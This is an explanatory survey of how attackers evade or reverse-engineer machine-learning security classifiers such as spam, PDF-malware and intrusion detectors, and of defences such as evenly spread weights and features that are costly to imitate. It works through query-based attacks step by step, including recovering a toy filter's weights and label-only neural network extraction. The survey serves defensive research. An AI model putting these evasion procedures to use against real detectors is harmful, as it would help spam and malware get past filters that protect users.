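# Making classifiers harder to reverse-engineer: costly features, even weights and the risk of overfitting

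## How classifiers are evaded, and two ways of making that harder

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. In computer security, the categories are usually harmful and harmless. Spam filters sort emails this way, malware detectors sort files, and intrusion detectors sort network traffic. Developers often build classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the sorting rule from past examples instead of a person writing it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still counts most industrial uses of AI as prediction of this general kind, despite the spread of systems that generate text and images.

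In security, people who send harmful items want the classifier to fail, and they change what they send until it does. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of research on the problem, dates the first work to 2004 and 2005, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave it readable. One of several defenses is to build the classifier so that its rule is harder for an attacker to learn and exploit.

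### A spam filter with three words

A *feature* is a measured property of an item. Take a toy spam filter with three features: whether an email contains the word "pills", the word "free" and the word "meeting". A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a number, its *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, the *bias*, and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the score is

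$$\text{score} = 3\cdot\text{pills} + 1\cdot\text{free} - 2\cdot\text{meeting} - 1.5$$

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the filter blocks anything that scores above zero. (The bias and the threshold do the same job. Dropping the −1.5 and blocking everything above 1.5 would give the same filter.)

An email offering "free pills" scores 2.5, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer changes only "pills" to "p1lls", the filter no longer adds the 3 for "pills", so the score falls to −0.5 and the email gets through. According to Biggio and Roli, real spammers also disguised words typical of spam, and they added words typical of legitimate mail. Early attacks on linear filters started with the words that had the largest absolute weights, to keep the changes few and the message legible.

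If the three words instead have weights 2, 2 and −2 and the bias stays the same, "Free pills" still scores 2.5. Disguising "pills" brings the score down only to 0.5, and so does adding "meeting", so the spammer has to do both. Spreading the weight has doubled the number of changes needed. But the filter now also blocks a harmless email, "Are you free on Tuesday?", which scored −0.5 under the old weights and scores 0.5 under the new ones. Much of the work on even weights tries to make evasion harder without causing too many errors of this kind.

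### Training and overfitting

A filter with thousands of words has too many weights to set by hand, so the developer collects emails, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and runs an algorithm that looks for weights that make few errors on those examples. The set of all classifiers the algorithm could produce is its *hypothesis space*. For the toy filter, this space contains every possible choice of three weights and a bias. A method that can also learn combinations, such as counting "free" against an email only when "meeting" is absent, has a larger hypothesis space.

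A richer space allows a closer fit to the training examples, but this can lead to *overfitting*, which means fitting accidents of the training data at the expense of *generalisation*, or performance on new items. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the extreme case of a lookup table that stores the right answer for every training example. It makes no errors on those examples but is useless on anything else. A linear rule generalises more easily, though it may be too simple for intricate data.

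The usual remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty on complicated rules during training. In the notation of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, training selects

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here Ω is the hypothesis space, ℓ measures the error on a training example x with correct label y, and ρ measures how complicated the rule f is. The number λ sets how much complexity counts relative to error. When λ = 0, only the error counts, while a large λ favours simple rules. The penalty ρ can be simply the sum of the squared weights.

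All of this assumes that new items are statistically similar to the training data, an assumption called stationarity. It often fails on its own, and an attacker can make it fail deliberately. Barreno and colleagues regard learning when stationarity fails as the central problem of the field.

### Attacks on the finished classifier and attacks on its training data

The same 2010 paper sorts attacks along three axes, which most later work has kept. One axis, influence, separates *causative* attacks, which alter the training data, from *exploratory* attacks, which exploit the finished classifier without changing its training. These are now commonly called *poisoning* and *evasion*, and Biggio and Roli treat the two pairs of terms as equivalent. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, and lists extracting a model through queries as a separate attack.

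The second axis is the kind of damage. An *integrity* attack gets harmful items accepted, and an *availability* attack makes the system unusable for legitimate traffic, usually by getting harmless items blocked. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with a spam filter:

| | Harmful items get in | Legitimate users suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on training data | Send innocent emails built from the words of a planned spam, so that the retrained filter accepts the spam | Put ordinary words into spam, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary email |
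| Attack on the finished filter | Disguise or replace the telltale words | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and complaints flood the victim's inbox |

In the example for the top left cell, the attacker wants to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends a harmless rearrangement, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages, so if it retrains on the harmless one, it learns to accept the pitch.

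The remaining axis is specificity, which Barreno and colleagues describe as a spectrum. A *targeted* attacker has to get one particular item accepted, while an *indiscriminate* attacker is satisfied with any harmful item that passes. The difference matters a good deal for even weights, because a spammer who must deliver the words "free pills" has to make two changes to pass the second toy filter, but a spammer who will settle for any advertisement can write a different email from scratch.

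Evasion often begins with *queries*, in which the attacker submits items and notes which ones the classifier accepts. *Reverse engineering* means learning enough from the answers to evade or copy the classifier. The number of queries needed depends on what the attacker already knows. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of rule the classifier uses might need a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole space of items, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few. Lowd and Meek had already begun to develop a theory of how many queries an attacker needs.

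An attacker can also evade a classifier without querying it first. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, an online service that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, such as the number of fonts or the length of the author's name, and took a vote among 1,000 decision trees. The attackers could alter 68 of the features by inserting content that PDF viewers ignore, though they could only increase 33 of those. They gathered their own PDF files, trained a substitute classifier on them, modified 100 malicious files until the substitute accepted them, and sent PDFrate only the finished files. Before modification, the malicious files scored almost 100% for maliciousness. Afterwards their median score was about 33%, or about 28% when the attackers also had PDFrate's training data and knew its algorithm.

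Most of the attack's success therefore came from knowing the features, and knowing the rest added little. Limiting queries would not have helped against this attack. Any protection had to come from the features or from how the classifier combined them.

### Two routes and two costs

Barreno and colleagues discuss the defensive idea in two sentences of a survey of possible defences. They write that a complex hypothesis space may make it hard for an attacker to infer precisely what the classifier has learned, but that the designer must balance this complexity against the ability to generalise, for instance through regularisation. They did not test the idea experimentally and called their treatment of defences tentative.

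Barreno and colleagues had a few encouraging cases. If a program generates text by picking each word based on the word before it, a detector that counts single words may be unable to distinguish the result from the original, but one that looks at runs of three words can. Anagram, an intrusion detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2006, applied the same idea to network traffic. It examined sequences of three to seven bytes, so it caught attacks designed to match normal traffic one byte at a time. Barreno and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether these cases pointed to a general trend and whether the gains would outweigh the overfitting and the need for more data.

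Eight years later the idea had become a recognised category of defence. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) describe methods that make the learned model more complex so that an attacker with a limited number of probes cannot effectively reverse-engineer it. The designer can use features that are difficult to mimic or balance the weights across features. Either way, the attacker should have to discover and imitate many features instead of a few. The added complexity can lead to overfitting, which hurts performance on new data and can leave the model open to attacks on its training data. Sethi and colleagues are critics of the approach, and their own experiments concern what happens after an evasion succeeds.

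Šrndić and Laskov drew both approaches from their experience breaking PDFrate. Designers choose features such as font and page counts because they are easy to compute, but these are side effects of how people make malicious files, and an attacker can change them without touching the malicious part. Features closer to the cause, such as short sequences taken from the malicious code, should be harder to fake. Where no such features exist, the designer can spread the discriminating power over as many features as possible, though this makes training much harder.

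The case for even weights began as an intuition. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis and colleagues (2017) still say that such weights would "intuitively" force an attacker to manipulate more features, then derive a more principled version that penalises the largest weight. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) suggests that evenness may be a poor measure of security because it ignores how the data are distributed. The toy filters support this, since a spam email that contains "pills" but neither of the other two words needs only one change to pass either filter.

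Overfitted models are well known in statistics to do badly on new data, but the evidence that overfitting also makes poisoning easier is weaker. Sethi and colleagues cite the 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues for this link, but that paper does not quite make the claim. It comes closest when it reports earlier theoretical work in which certain loss functions, combined with proper regularisation, limited the influence of contaminated data. Barreno and colleagues made the argument itself in their 2006 paper. They reasoned that regularisation removes complexity an attacker might exploit, and that a learner with more prior knowledge depends less on fitting the data exactly, which leaves less room for planted data to steer it. This is plausible, but they offered it as speculation. Simple models can still be poisoned, as the same group later showed with SpamBayes, a filter that scores every word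 independently.

Hiding or randomising the classifier's answers makes its rule harder to discover, but doesn't make a known rule harder to evade. Barreno and colleagues add that randomised answers still contain the same information in principle, so an attacker just has to work longer to extract it, and that accuracy on ordinary items may drop.

### What "complexity" refers to

Much of the confusion about these costs comes from the word "complexity", which covers at least three things in this literature.

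Sethi and colleagues call a model more complex when it has more coefficients and more features that matter. The second toy filter is the more complex of the two in that sense, since it relies on "free" as heavily as on "pills", but it is statistically simpler. The sum of its squared weights is 12, against 14 for the first filter, and its largest weight is 2, against 3, so a penalty on either quantity would favour it. Evening out the weights of a fixed set of features is therefore a kind of regularisation, and it is more likely to make the rule too blunt, as with the email about Tuesday, than to cause overfitting. Overfitting becomes a concern again when the designer adds thousands of weak features to spread the weight over, because each one is another chance to mistake a coincidence in the training data for a pattern. Extra features may also give someone poisoning the training data more to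 manipulate, although a cap on the weights limits the effect of any single feature.

Features can also be complex in that they are hard to compute or invert. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that some algorithms translate the raw data into an abstract space before classifying, and that an attacker who knows the boundary in that space may still struggle to construct an item that falls on the other side of it. The final rule can still be linear. Such features require more computation and often more data. There are 2⁵⁶ possible sequences of seven bytes, for example, and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. A classifier that puts weight on sequences that appear only once or twice in its training data is overfitting, even if the formula that adds up the score is simple.

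Barreno and colleagues had the hypothesis space in mind in 2010, and overfitting follows most directly from making it more complex. Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observe that a model with more capacity needs more data to avoid overfitting, and that designers have to find the right capacity by trial. Added capacity has a poor record as a defence. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a PDF detector with a curved decision boundary, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. They guessed that the boundary was safe because its mathematics was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli, whose own group took up the challenge, explain that this was wrong because an attacker can instead use the gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which to change the features. Šrndić and Laskov used this method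 against PDFrate in 2014.

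## Measuring the attacker's effort

An attacker can evade a classifier by using knowledge, queries or changes to the item, and a defence that increases how much of one is needed may not affect the others. In their attack on PDFrate, for instance, Šrndić and Laskov relied on knowledge and used no queries to explore the classifier.

The attacker's effort depends on how much they know about the classifier. An attacker who knows the features and every weight can work out the best change offline and submit the item once. An attacker with partial knowledge can do the same on a substitute classifier, but the target may block an item that the substitute accepted. An attacker who knows nothing about the weights has to infer them from the classifier's answers, which takes many queries. Even in this case, most of the theory assumes that the attacker has the full list of features, which real attackers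 often lack.

### The price of changes

To put a price on changes, we need a distance c(x′, x) between the original malicious item x and the altered version x′. The attacker's best move then solves a small optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} c(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') < 0$$

Here g is the classifier's score, and a negative score means the classifier accepts the item. For features that are either present or absent, c is usually the number of features that differ between x′ and x.

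Some changes hurt the attacker more than others. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore give each feature its own cost per unit of change:

$$a(x') = \sum_i a_i \, |x'_i - x_i|$$

A spammer loses more by deleting the product's name than by deleting most other words, so the name gets a larger cost aᵢ. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) also allows an infinite cost for a feature that the attacker can't change. Estimating these costs for real features is harder than writing down the formula.

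*Hardness of evasion* is the average of the attacker's minimum cost over malicious items. In the notation of *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*,

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \text{malicious})}\left[\, c(x^*, x) \,\right]$$

The first of the two earlier toy spam filters has weights of 3, 1 and −2 for "pills", "free" and "meeting", and the second has weights of 2, 2 and −2. If 60% of spam contains "free pills" and the other 40% contains only "pills", one change is always enough to evade the first filter, so its hardness of evasion is 1. Evading the second filter takes two changes for the first kind of spam and one for the second, so its hardness of evasion is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Unlike evenness, this measure depends on the spam as well as the weights.

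Because x\* is the true minimum, the formula describes an attacker who knows everything. An attacker who knows less will make at least as many changes, and usually more. S is an average, so it can be high even when some attacks need very few changes. If half of all malicious items need one change and half need nineteen, the hardness of evasion is ten.

The average suits a defender who faces many targeted attackers. It says little about an indiscriminate attacker, whose goal Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sum up as "any false negative", or missed harmful item. Such an attacker pays the smallest cost over the whole set M of items that would serve the purpose:

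$$\min_{x \in M} \; c(x^*, x)$$

Although the average effort in the example above is ten, the indiscriminate attacker's effort is still only one. Against the second toy filter it can be zero, since an advertisement that contains both "pills" and "meeting" already scores −1.5 and passes unchanged. Lowd and Meek note a similar limiting case for queries: an attacker who likes all items equally and already has one that the classifier accepts doesn't need to make any. A defender worried about this kind of attacker should focus on the few evasions that take the least effort, much more than on the mean.

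### Lowd and Meek's query problem

Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek asked what an attacker could achieve by experimenting on the classifier instead. Their attacker knows the features and the cost of changing each one, and has one item that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker can submit any combination of feature values to see whether the classifier blocks it, and tries to find an accepted item with the lowest possible cost. Lowd and Meek called this the *adversarial classifier reverse engineering* (ACRE) problem.

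A set of classifiers is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm, for every classifier in the set and every allowed cost function, finds an accepted item that costs at most k times the minimum, using a polynomial number of queries. "Polynomial" means that the number of queries grows like some fixed power of the number of features (and of the length of the numbers involved). The defender hopes for exponential growth, where every few extra features double the number of queries needed.

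For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get as close to the minimum as they like. The procedure is simple enough to run by hand on the first toy filter. Suppose each feature now measures how often a word occurs relative to its average, so it can take any value, including negative ones. The attacker has a blocked email with values (1, 1, 0) and an accepted one with values (0, 0, 1).

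1. Cross the boundary. Starting from the blocked email, the attacker changes one feature at a time to match the accepted email. At some point the answer flips, and the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. This takes at most d queries for d features. Here the first change, lowering "pills" from 1 to 0, is enough, and it also shows that the weight of "pills" is positive.
2. Choose a unit. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decisions, so the attacker can call the weight of "pills" 1. (It is really 3.)
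3. Close in on the boundary. By repeatedly halving the interval between a blocked value and an accepted one, the attacker finds that the answer flips when "pills" is at about 1/6.
4. Step back by one unit, to −5/6. The email is now a known distance from the boundary, namely 1 in the attacker's units.
5. Search along every other feature. The attacker moves one feature in growing steps until the answer flips, then narrows down the crossing point by halving. If the crossing lies at distance t, the weight is 1/t in absolute size. "Free" has to rise by 3, so its weight is 1/3. "Meeting" has to fall by 1.5, so its weight is −2/3. If even a very large move in both directions changes nothing, the attacker records the weight as zero.
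6. Pick the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost, return to the spam that the attacker actually wants to send, and move that one feature until the filter accepts the result.

The recovered weights 1, 1/3 and −2/3 are the true weights divided by three. The number of queries per search grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, so the total is roughly the number of features times a modest factor.

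The last step has a consequence for even weights. When features can move without limit and costs add up linearly, the attacker never needs to change more than one feature, because whichever one gives the most score per unit of cost will always be the best buy. If the original item's score lies a distance g above the boundary, the minimum cost is

$$\frac{g}{\max_i |w_i| / a_i}$$

With equal costs, "free pills" has a minimum cost of 2.5/3, or about 0.83, under the first filter and 2.5/2, or 1.25, under the second. The minimum cost is still 50% higher under the second filter, but only because its maximum weight is lower. The attacker changes one feature in both cases. The argument that even weights force an attacker to alter many features depends on a limit to how far each feature can move.

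The attacker's task looks harder when the features are words, which can only be present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up to almost exactly the threshold. Finding that combination amounts to the classic problem of choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total.

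But the attacker can ignore this difficulty. If every change takes the same effort, Lowd and Meek's second algorithm starts from the accepted email and lists its differences from the desired spam. It drops any difference that isn't needed to get past the filter, then tries to replace pairs of differences with a single new one, and stops when neither move works. The resulting email never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would help more than the current email's two least helpful changes combined, and the algorithm would have made that swap.

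### What the attack cost against real spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested this second algorithm on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. One filter used naive Bayes, which estimates each word's weight separately, and the other used a maximum entropy model, which fits all the weights together. They set both to block 10% of legitimate mail in their test set. Each simulated attacker knew one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most frequent English words in the training data, or 1,000 random ones. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times.

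| Words known to the attacker | Filter | Median changes | Maximum changes | Median queries | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 frequent words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
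| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 64 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median attack came within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. Using 1,000 frequent words instead of the dictionary cut the median number of queries by a factor of ten or more, but raised the number of changes from 23 to 34 for one filter and from 10 to 12 for the other.

In the median case, attacking the naive Bayes filter took two to three times as many changes and queries as attacking the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights. This is early evidence that spreading weight more evenly across features makes a filter harder to attack, but the two filters were trained by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evenness. The filters were matched on how much legitimate mail they blocked, but they may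 have caught different amounts of spam.

The table also leaves out the runs in which the attacker never crossed the boundary, and these support the opposite conclusion. They made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. The attacker could swap only words in the body of the email, and in these runs other features influenced the outcome too strongly for that to work. A few heavily weighted features that the attacker couldn't change therefore gave more protection in these runs than any number of lightly weighted ones that it could. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails.

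Whether 261,000 queries is a lot depends on the service. An attacker who sends one test email per second would need three days, or 75 days for the worst case of 6.5 million queries. The provider could notice this traffic or retrain the filter in the meantime. However, Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they say that domain knowledge can significantly reduce the number of queries.

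### Evading without finding the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features recovers the whole linear rule before using it. Nelson and colleagues showed that the attacker can skip this step, and extended the theory to any classifier for which either the blocked items or the accepted items form a *convex* set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex. Anomaly detectors that block everything outside a sphere around normal behaviour also qualify, because the accepted items form a convex set.

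In the first case, the blocked set is convex. The attacker picks a budget C and spends all of it on changing a single feature in one direction, then repeats this for every feature in both directions, making 2d queries in total. If the classifier blocks all of these items, it must also block everything between them, including every item that costs C or less, so C is too small. If it accepts even one, the attacker has an evading item and can try a smaller C. Each round narrows the range in which the minimum cost can lie. The attacker stops when the best item found is close enough to the minimum, without learning what the boundary looks like elsewhere.

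With 10,000 features, a starting range whose upper limit is 1,000 times the lower one, and a tolerance of 10% above the minimum, the search takes seven rounds and at most 140,000 queries. For a linear classifier, the attacker can rule out half the directions in advance, which reduces the maximum to 70,000. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined version that needs on the order of d√L queries for d features and L rounds, compared with dL for the simple version. At a tolerance of 10%, its guarantee is no better than the simple version's, and it saves queries only when the attacker wants much greater precision. No method with fewer than d queries can do well against every classifier of this kind, so adding features does increase the number of queries needed, but only in proportion.

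When the accepted set is convex, as with the sphere around normal behaviour, Nelson and colleagues use a random walk to sample from it and repeatedly cut away the part that can't contain an item the attacker would prefer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows as d⁵, where d is the number of features. This is polynomial, but it comes to ten billion queries for 100 features and 10²⁰ for 10,000, so a proof that evasion is "efficient" in this sense is no evidence that anyone could carry it out.

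True exponential protection also exists in theory, under narrower conditions. If the blocked set is convex and the attacker measures changes by straight-line distance, which favours many small changes over one big one, some classifiers force an exponential number of queries. For 100 features and an attacker who accepts up to 10% more than the minimum distance, Nelson and colleagues' lower bound is about 10³⁷ queries. The bound falls to about 1.3 million if the attacker accepts twice the minimum, and an attacker who accepts a little over ten times the minimum can use the simple method above. This protection depends on a curved boundary, because an attacker can recover a linear rule outright and then compute the nearest accepted point under any distance. Other kinds of curvature may not help. On a research page, Lowd reports 2013 work with Stevens in which classifiers that combine several linear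 boundaries proved vulnerable to similar attacks.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker faces obstacles missing from the model. The classifier's answers may be noisy, and the attacker may know only some of the features. Queries must be real emails or files, so the attacker has to construct an object with the desired feature values, which is generally difficult. The queries also cluster around the item the attacker wants to send, which makes the attacker's intention easier to spot.

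### Do even weights cost the attacker more queries?

The answer depends first on what the classifier returns. If it returns the exact score, evenness makes no difference. A linear model with d features has d weights and one bias, and each answer is a linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns, so any d + 1 independent queries determine all of them. For the first toy filter, an empty email scores −1.5, which is the bias. Emails that contain only "pills", only "free" and only "meeting" score 1.5, −0.5 and −3.5, and subtracting the bias gives 3, 1 and −2. The same four queries on the second filter return −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −3.5, and so 2, 2 and −2. A filter with 10,000 features gives itself away in 10,001 queries however its designer has arranged the weights. (An attacker who expects most of the weights to be zero can manage with fewer.)

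If the classifier returns only a label, each answer carries at most one bit of information, so determining 10,000 weights to ten bits each takes at least 100,000 queries. Fewer are enough if most of the weights are zero. In Lowd and Meek's first procedure, two queries can rule out a feature with zero weight, while a feature with a nonzero weight also needs a full search. Suppose a full search takes 20 queries. If only 100 of the 10,000 features have nonzero weights, the attacker needs about 10,000 × 2 + 100 × 20 = 22,000 queries. Spreading the weight across all the features raises this tenfold, to 10,000 × 22 = 220,000.

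The gain is real but limited, because with these numbers the ratio can never exceed eleven, however many features the designer adds. It also depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. If all the weights have the same absolute size and the attacker knows this, only the signs remain to be found. The attacker starts from an item just on the accepted side of the boundary, raises one feature by a unit and sees whether the answer flips. One query per feature is enough, so the attacker needs 10,000 queries instead of 220,000, which is fewer than the lopsided classifier required. In spam filtering, the attacker can guess many of the signs without any queries.

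Real defences don't make the weights perfectly even, so the number of queries an attacker needs should fall somewhere between these figures. Wherever it falls, it is a weak reason to prefer even weights. The number of changes the attacker has to make is a better reason, because learning every weight doesn't remove the need to make them.

### If the defender can learn it, can the attacker?

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argue that this arithmetic still applies to a more complex model, as long as the defender can train it efficiently.

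Their proof is short. Let H be the defender's hypothesis space, and suppose that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal classifier in H from a reasonable number of examples, whatever distribution they come from. The defender uses this algorithm to learn a classifier h. The attacker then collects items, records how h labels them and runs the same algorithm on the results. Since h belongs to H, some classifier in H fits the attacker's data perfectly, so the algorithm will return a classifier that agrees with h almost everywhere. The attacker's problem is, if anything, easier than the defender's, because there may be no classifier in H that fits the defender's data exactly.

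Vorobeychik and Li tested this on the Enron email collection with naive Bayes and a support vector machine, which finds the linear boundary with the widest margin between the classes. They trained a filter, used the same algorithm to train a simulated attacker's model on the filter's outputs, and compared the two. The results broadly followed the theory, more closely for the support vector machine, which was the more effective learner.

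The argument is sound, but the theorem alone doesn't show that reverse engineering is easy in practice. The attacker has to know the hypothesis space, be able to compute the same features as the defender, and have items from the same distribution. Spammers don't generally have a representative sample of other people's legitimate mail. "Efficient" again means polynomial. If the defender needed half a million labelled messages, the attacker may need a comparable number of answers from the classifier, and a service can limit how many it gives.

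Finding a nearly optimal linear classifier on arbitrary noisy data is computationally hard in the worst case, so even linear classifiers don't clearly satisfy the theorem's formal condition. This doesn't protect them from reverse-engineering, because the attacker's data are free of noise and standard methods quickly fit a linear rule to such data.

A more serious gap lies between copying a classifier and evading it. Vorobeychik and Li measure success by average agreement over ordinary items, and they present their result as a generalisation of the work on ACRE. But an evader needs one accepted item near a particular malicious one, in a region where ordinary items may be rare. Lowd and Meek's example of a classifier that resists their attack shows the difference. It accepts exactly two items and blocks everything else, and the attacker knows only the one farther from the malicious item. If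 both accepted items are rare, the rule "block everything" agrees with this classifier almost perfectly, so it counts as successful reverse engineering under the theorem. But the rule doesn't help the attacker find the nearer item, which could take an exponential number of guesses.

Such a classifier would be useless as a spam filter, and for ordinary models the theorem's practical lesson probably holds. Making a model more complex raises the attacker's need for data roughly in step with the defender's own. An advantage that only the defender enjoys has to come from somewhere else, such as features that the attacker can't compute or can't change. (Vorobeychik and Li also consider switching at random between classifiers, which makes the attacker's copy less accurate.)

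### Neural networks

Since 2020, cryptographers have studied how to recover neural networks exactly from their answers, and their results quantify how much the attacker's effort depends on whether those answers are scores or labels. They usually target a fully connected network of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its decision boundary bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who locates enough bends can work out which ones belong to the same neuron, recover that neuron's weights and move on to the next layer.

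For networks that reveal their raw scores, researchers had a polynomial-time extraction method by 2024 and demonstrated the complete attack on trained networks in 2026. For networks that reveal only labels, the first attack, in 2024, took exponential time, and Carlini and colleagues published one in 2025 that they claimed was polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo then found a flaw in that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The attack relies on a reasonable number of queries being enough to observe every neuron switching on or off. Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer to recognise digits and items of clothing, and found neurons that almost never switched. The chance of observing a switch fell exponentially with depth. Missing a neuron that is always off doesn't affect the attack, but missing one that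 is always on corrupts the recovery of every later layer.

The same paper shows that an attacker can largely overcome this difficulty, which had looked like the kind of protection through complexity that a defender might want. The attacker can infer the combined effect of the stuck neurons from the layer above, where bends are easier to find. The copy's internal weights may then differ from the original's, but it gives the same outputs as long as those neurons stay stuck, which they nearly always do.

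A year later, the same researchers carried out the whole label-only attack on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The networks were tiny, with around 14,000 parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. Copying the smaller networks took about 2³²·³ queries, or some 5 billion, and the larger ones about 2³⁶·⁶, or 106 billion. At 1,000 queries per second, that would take two months for the smaller networks and more than three years for the larger ones.

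Two extra layers added about 4% to the number of parameters and multiplied the number of queries by 20. Most of that increase reflects how many bends the researchers chose to collect. They collected 20,000 for the smaller networks and 400,000 for the larger ones, using roughly 265,000 queries per bend in both cases. Two depths are too few to establish how the number of queries grows with depth. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude in sorting the bends by neuron, but this saves computation without reducing the number of queries.

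The attacks by Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any list of numbers as input. A malware detector accepts files, so an attacker would first have to build billions of files with precisely chosen feature values. Recovering the linear filter with 10,000 features from labels alone takes a few hundred thousand queries, less than a ten-thousandth of the number needed for a network with a similar number of parameters. Hiding a neural network's scores therefore protects its exact weights well but does much less to stop evasion, because an attacker with a good substitute, like the one Šrndić and Laskov trained, may never need the exact weights.

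## Choosing features that are costly to imitate

An attacker who knows a classifier's rule, or has trained a good substitute for it, still has to produce an email, file or app with the right feature values. How hard that is depends on the features. A spammer can quickly delete a hashtag but can't easily move a network of hacked servers to another country. A classifier that relies mainly on features like server location can therefore stay hard to evade even after its weights have leaked.

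### What makes a change expensive

Some changes break the attack itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, describe a detector for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of its features records whether the site calls the hash function that mining requires. A site that drops the call no longer earns anything. (This works only if the detector also recognises the function under other names.)

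Other changes cost money. Renting a server costs more than registering a domain name, so a count of servers is more expensive to change than a count of domains. Some changes depend on someone else. A malware author can strip a digital signature from a file but can't add one from Microsoft. Other changes attract attention. A spammer might dilute spam with harmless tweets, but a simple filter can catch an account that tweets more often than 99% of users.

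Finally, some features are hard to invert, which means an attacker may know exactly which values would pass and still have no way to construct an item that has them.

The distance measures from the theory of evasion capture little of this. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker can move an item a long way with almost no effort by inserting many instructions that do nothing. Removing a single JavaScript tag moves the item very little but may disable the malware.

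A designer can sometimes make a feature harder to imitate by measuring the same thing differently. Barreno and colleagues cite a spam filter by Sculley and colleagues that matches words inexactly, so that added, missing or swapped characters don't hide them. A spammer gains nothing by writing "p1lls" for "pills" against such a filter. Barreno and colleagues also warn about features that accompany attacks only by accident. An attacker loses nothing by changing a feature of that kind. Mahoney and Chan, for example, found that in a DARPA test set for intrusion detectors, a detector could tell attacks from normal traffic by quirks of how the data was produced.

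### Ranking features by cost

Chen and colleagues worked through a full ranking for spam links on Twitter. A spam link usually sends the user through a chain of redirects to a final page with the harmful content. The classifier used 25 features of the chain, the servers behind it and the account that posted the link. For each feature, the researchers judged separately how much it would cost a spammer to lower the value and to raise it. Six of the 25 show the pattern:

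| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains per server hosting the final pages | High | Negligible | The spammer must rent more servers from hosts that tolerate abuse |
| Geographic distance the redirects cover | High | Negligible | The spammer uses whatever machines are available and can't choose their location |
| Countries in the redirect chain | Medium | Negligible | A narrower chain is less flexible and harder to maintain |
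| Domains in the redirect chain | Low | Negligible | Fewer domains make the chain easier to take down |
| Tweets by the account | Negligible | Medium | Very active accounts stand out |
| Hashtags in the tweet | Negligible | Low | Extra hashtags look suspicious |

The direction in which a spammer must change a feature matters as much as the feature itself. Spammers reuse servers to save money, so their servers carry unusually many domains. To look legitimate, a spammer has to lower that number, which is expensive. If legitimate links had the higher values, the feature would give no protection, because raising the number costs almost nothing.

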